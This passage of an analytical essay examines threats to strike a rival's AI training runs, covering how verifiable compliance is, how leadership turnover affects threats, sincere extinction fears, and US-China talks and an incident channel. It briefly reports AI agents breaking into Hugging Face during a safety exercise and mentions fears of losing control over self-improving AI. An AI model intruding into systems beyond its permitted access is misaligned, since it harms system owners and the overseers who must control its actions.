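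These problems affect *q* as well as the leader's decision to make the threat. Suppose he strikes with probability 0.60 when he believes the rival is defying him, and never otherwise. If his analysts wrongly accuse a compliant rival 1 time in 12, *q* is 0.05, and in the earlier table the rival complies. If they wrongly accuse it 1 time in 4, *q* is 0.15 and the rival hardens, even though the leader's intentions are the same and only his information is worse.

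Poor monitoring also makes cheating attractive. The rival could suspend the run at the named site and secretly restart it elsewhere. If the leader's analysts would catch this only 1 time in 4, the chance of a strike is again 0.15. The rival then loses 15 on average by cheating, plus the expense of moving, compared with 35 by complying. To prevent this, the leader could demand that the rival stop all advanced training, but that would be more painful to accept and far harder to check.

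A more frightening leader doesn't solve any of this. If he is quicker to attack when he suspects cheating, false accusations become more dangerous for a rival that has done what he asked. Inspectors would help, since they could look inside the building, but a government that lets them in gives a hostile country a chance to learn its secrets, and perhaps where to aim. AI Frontiers similarly argues that spying on a project to see whether it is dangerous also helps a rival copy it.

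### When the leader leaves office

A rival that suspends a training run can restart it as soon as the danger passes, whereas a destroyed data centre would take time to rebuild. If the rival fears this particular leader more than it fears his country, it has a reason to keep its saved model and wait for a calmer successor.

A rival waiting out an American president knows roughly how long the wait will be. Trump's term ends in January 2029, just over two years from now. A rival that expected its project to take much longer might accept a pause fairly readily, since it would delay the project rather than end it. That makes compliance more likely but also less useful to the United States. A rival that expected to finish in six months would gain nothing by waiting for the next president.

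The leader's promises may end with his term too. A successor could attack a country that had already stopped its project, or make new demands of it. Iran saw Trump leave a nuclear agreement that his predecessor had signed. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He presumably meant this to be friendly, but taken literally, the assurance lasts only while both men are in office.

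Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, so a Chinese threat or promise might last longer. But he doesn't have much of a reputation for madness.

### A leader who really is afraid

A leader might threaten war over a training run because he sincerely believes the run could kill everyone. Suppose he thinks the rival's project has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and that a strike would cut this to 5 percent but have a 4 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. If he considers extinction at least as bad as nuclear war, striking is the safer choice by his estimates.

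Now suppose the rival's leaders put the danger from their project at 0.1 percent, and think a strike would cut it to 0.05 percent. To them, he is accepting a risk of nuclear war 80 times as large as the risk he would remove. His preferences are quite ordinary, since he doesn't want everyone to die, but because his beliefs about AI differ from theirs, he looks to them like Ellsberg's madman with extreme preferences. They may not care whether he differs from them in preferences or beliefs, because either way he seems willing to risk a war over what they see as a small danger.

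This fear isn't necessarily eccentric. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, even its allies would be gravely concerned, because they could suffer from a loss of control too. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis doubt that powerful governments have the foresight to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's project, or cyber commands to prepare attacks on it. That is probably true, but preparing a cyberattack is much easier than deciding to launch missiles at a nuclear power.

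A sincerely frightened leader may find it easier than a merely angry one to convince the rival that compliance will end the threat. If he fears only one kind of project, the rival has some reason to think he will leave it alone once that project stops. His madness, if it is madness, would concern a single issue, which is the kind McManus expects to help. His assurance is less credible if he mainly fears domination by the rival, because he would then have reason to keep the rival weak in other ways too. It also fails if he thinks all advanced AI is deadly, because as chips and algorithms improve, he might need to close smaller and smaller data centres to feel safe, and the rival could not tell where his demands would end.

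The rival will want to know whether he has stopped his own country's projects. A leader who calls superintelligence fatal while his own companies race to build it will sound as though he wants a monopoly. Pausing those projects would be convincing because it would require a real sacrifice. It would also reduce the rival's loss from complying, since much of what a country loses by stopping is its place in the race. If a mutual pause cut the loss from stopping from 20 to 5, the rival in the second row of the table would lose only 10 in total by complying, compared with 23 by hardening and 40 by refusing. If it fully trusted the promise of restraint, it would give in to any risk of attack above 5 percent. That is about the risk the sane leader's threat already carried, so a leader willing to pause his own project would have little need to seem mad.

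If he could persuade the rival's leaders that the danger was real, he might not need a threat. They would want to stop, or at least slow down, for their own sake. But he would find it hard to persuade them of the danger while also trying to convince them that he is irrational, because they are unlikely to accept scientific warnings from someone they think has lost his judgment.

### Washington as the threatener

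If Trump made the threat to China, his record of bombing Iran would make it more credible, but China, like North Korea, could respond with nuclear weapons. So Chinese leaders would probably estimate a much lower *p* than Iran's leaders would.

Washington would also struggle to tell whether Beijing had complied. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than Western ones because they work closely with a government that can watch its population with few restrictions. Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps outsiders judge what the models can do, but only after training is over. The United States would therefore be more likely to accuse China wrongly, and China would have more reason to fear that compliance wouldn't protect it.

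China would also lose a great deal by complying. According to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A suspension would require China to stop trying. If the United States carried on, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the demand was really meant to make the American lead permanent. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, so he would have trouble claiming that he was only worried about safety.

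The United States also has milder ways to slow China down, especially its restrictions on exports of advanced chips. Because these are safer than a missile strike, the threat of a strike is less believable. The restrictions may also make assurance harder, because China gets less in return for giving in if it expects them to continue whatever it does. The United States tightened them just before the November summit.

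### Beijing as the threatener

If Beijing made the threat, it could check compliance more easily. AI Frontiers described security at the leading American laboratories as "shockingly lax," though that was in 2025. But China would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories, and stopping one company's run would leave the others working. The American government would also have to make a private company obey a Chinese demand, which would be humiliating for any president.

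He might find that few local voters would mind losing the data centre. Americans favoured restricting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by IBTimes UK. When Rezaei made his threat, people on social media jokingly suggested facilities near their homes as targets. They would probably feel differently if China actually fired missiles at one.

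A Chinese strike on American soil would risk a nuclear war, so Beijing would need to convince the Americans that it was desperate or reckless. Xi could point to how much China might lose if the United States got superintelligence first, but that is a claim about China's interests, which he could make calmly. If he suddenly began to rave about data centres after years of careful public behaviour, American analysts would look for a political motive, as the Soviets might have with Nixon.

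China could threaten American-run data centres in the Gulf with less risk, because an attack there would not hit American territory. Iran has already carried out such an attack without causing a nuclear war. But Iran was already at war with the United States, so it had much less to lose than China would. Stargate UAE is also close to an air base that hosts American troops. And an attack in the Gulf would leave American companies free to train their models at home, so the safer threat would be less useful.

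### What the US-China dialogue could add

On 25 September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers that term for AI in general. The Chinese government called them an AI dialogue. Its foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of words, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The governments also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the passages from both announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

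The difference in wording could matter in a crisis. In the MAIM proposal, superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything. As Trump uses the term, an order to stop developing super intelligence could cover almost any AI company in China. The leaders don't seem to have settled this at Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief account that is hard to check, says they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

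The passages quoted from the September announcements contain no promise to leave data centres alone, no provision for inspections and no duty to tell the other side about a training run. The Straits Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set more modest aims for the dialogue before the summit: preventing misunderstandings, exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release, and having a direct way to report serious incidents. Shared tests might eventually help the two countries agree on which abilities are dangerous, but they would not reveal a training run that one country was hiding.

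The talks could still help with assurance if officials used them to settle what a halt means, how the other side would check it and what would happen next. In the worked example, cutting false accusations from 1 in 4 to 1 in 12 lowers *q* from 0.15 to 0.05, enough to make the more frightening leader's rival comply instead of hardening. A sane leader would benefit from better checking too. But a leader who wants to seem mad runs the risk that his diplomats, like Milley, will reassure the rival so much that *p* falls along with *q*.

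The incident channel is closer to what the governments have agreed, though its details are still vague. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist whom VOA interviewed, thinks it might cover AI agents that break into computer systems. Each government would first need to make its companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which are serious enough to share.

This channel could be very useful during an ultimatum. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, during a safety exercise. If American agents accidentally did the same to a Chinese data centre while the president was threatening to destroy it, Chinese officials could easily think the attack had begun. American officials could use the channel to say it was an accident, but Chinese officials would have less reason to believe them if the White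 House had spent the past few months encouraging everyone to think the president might do anything.
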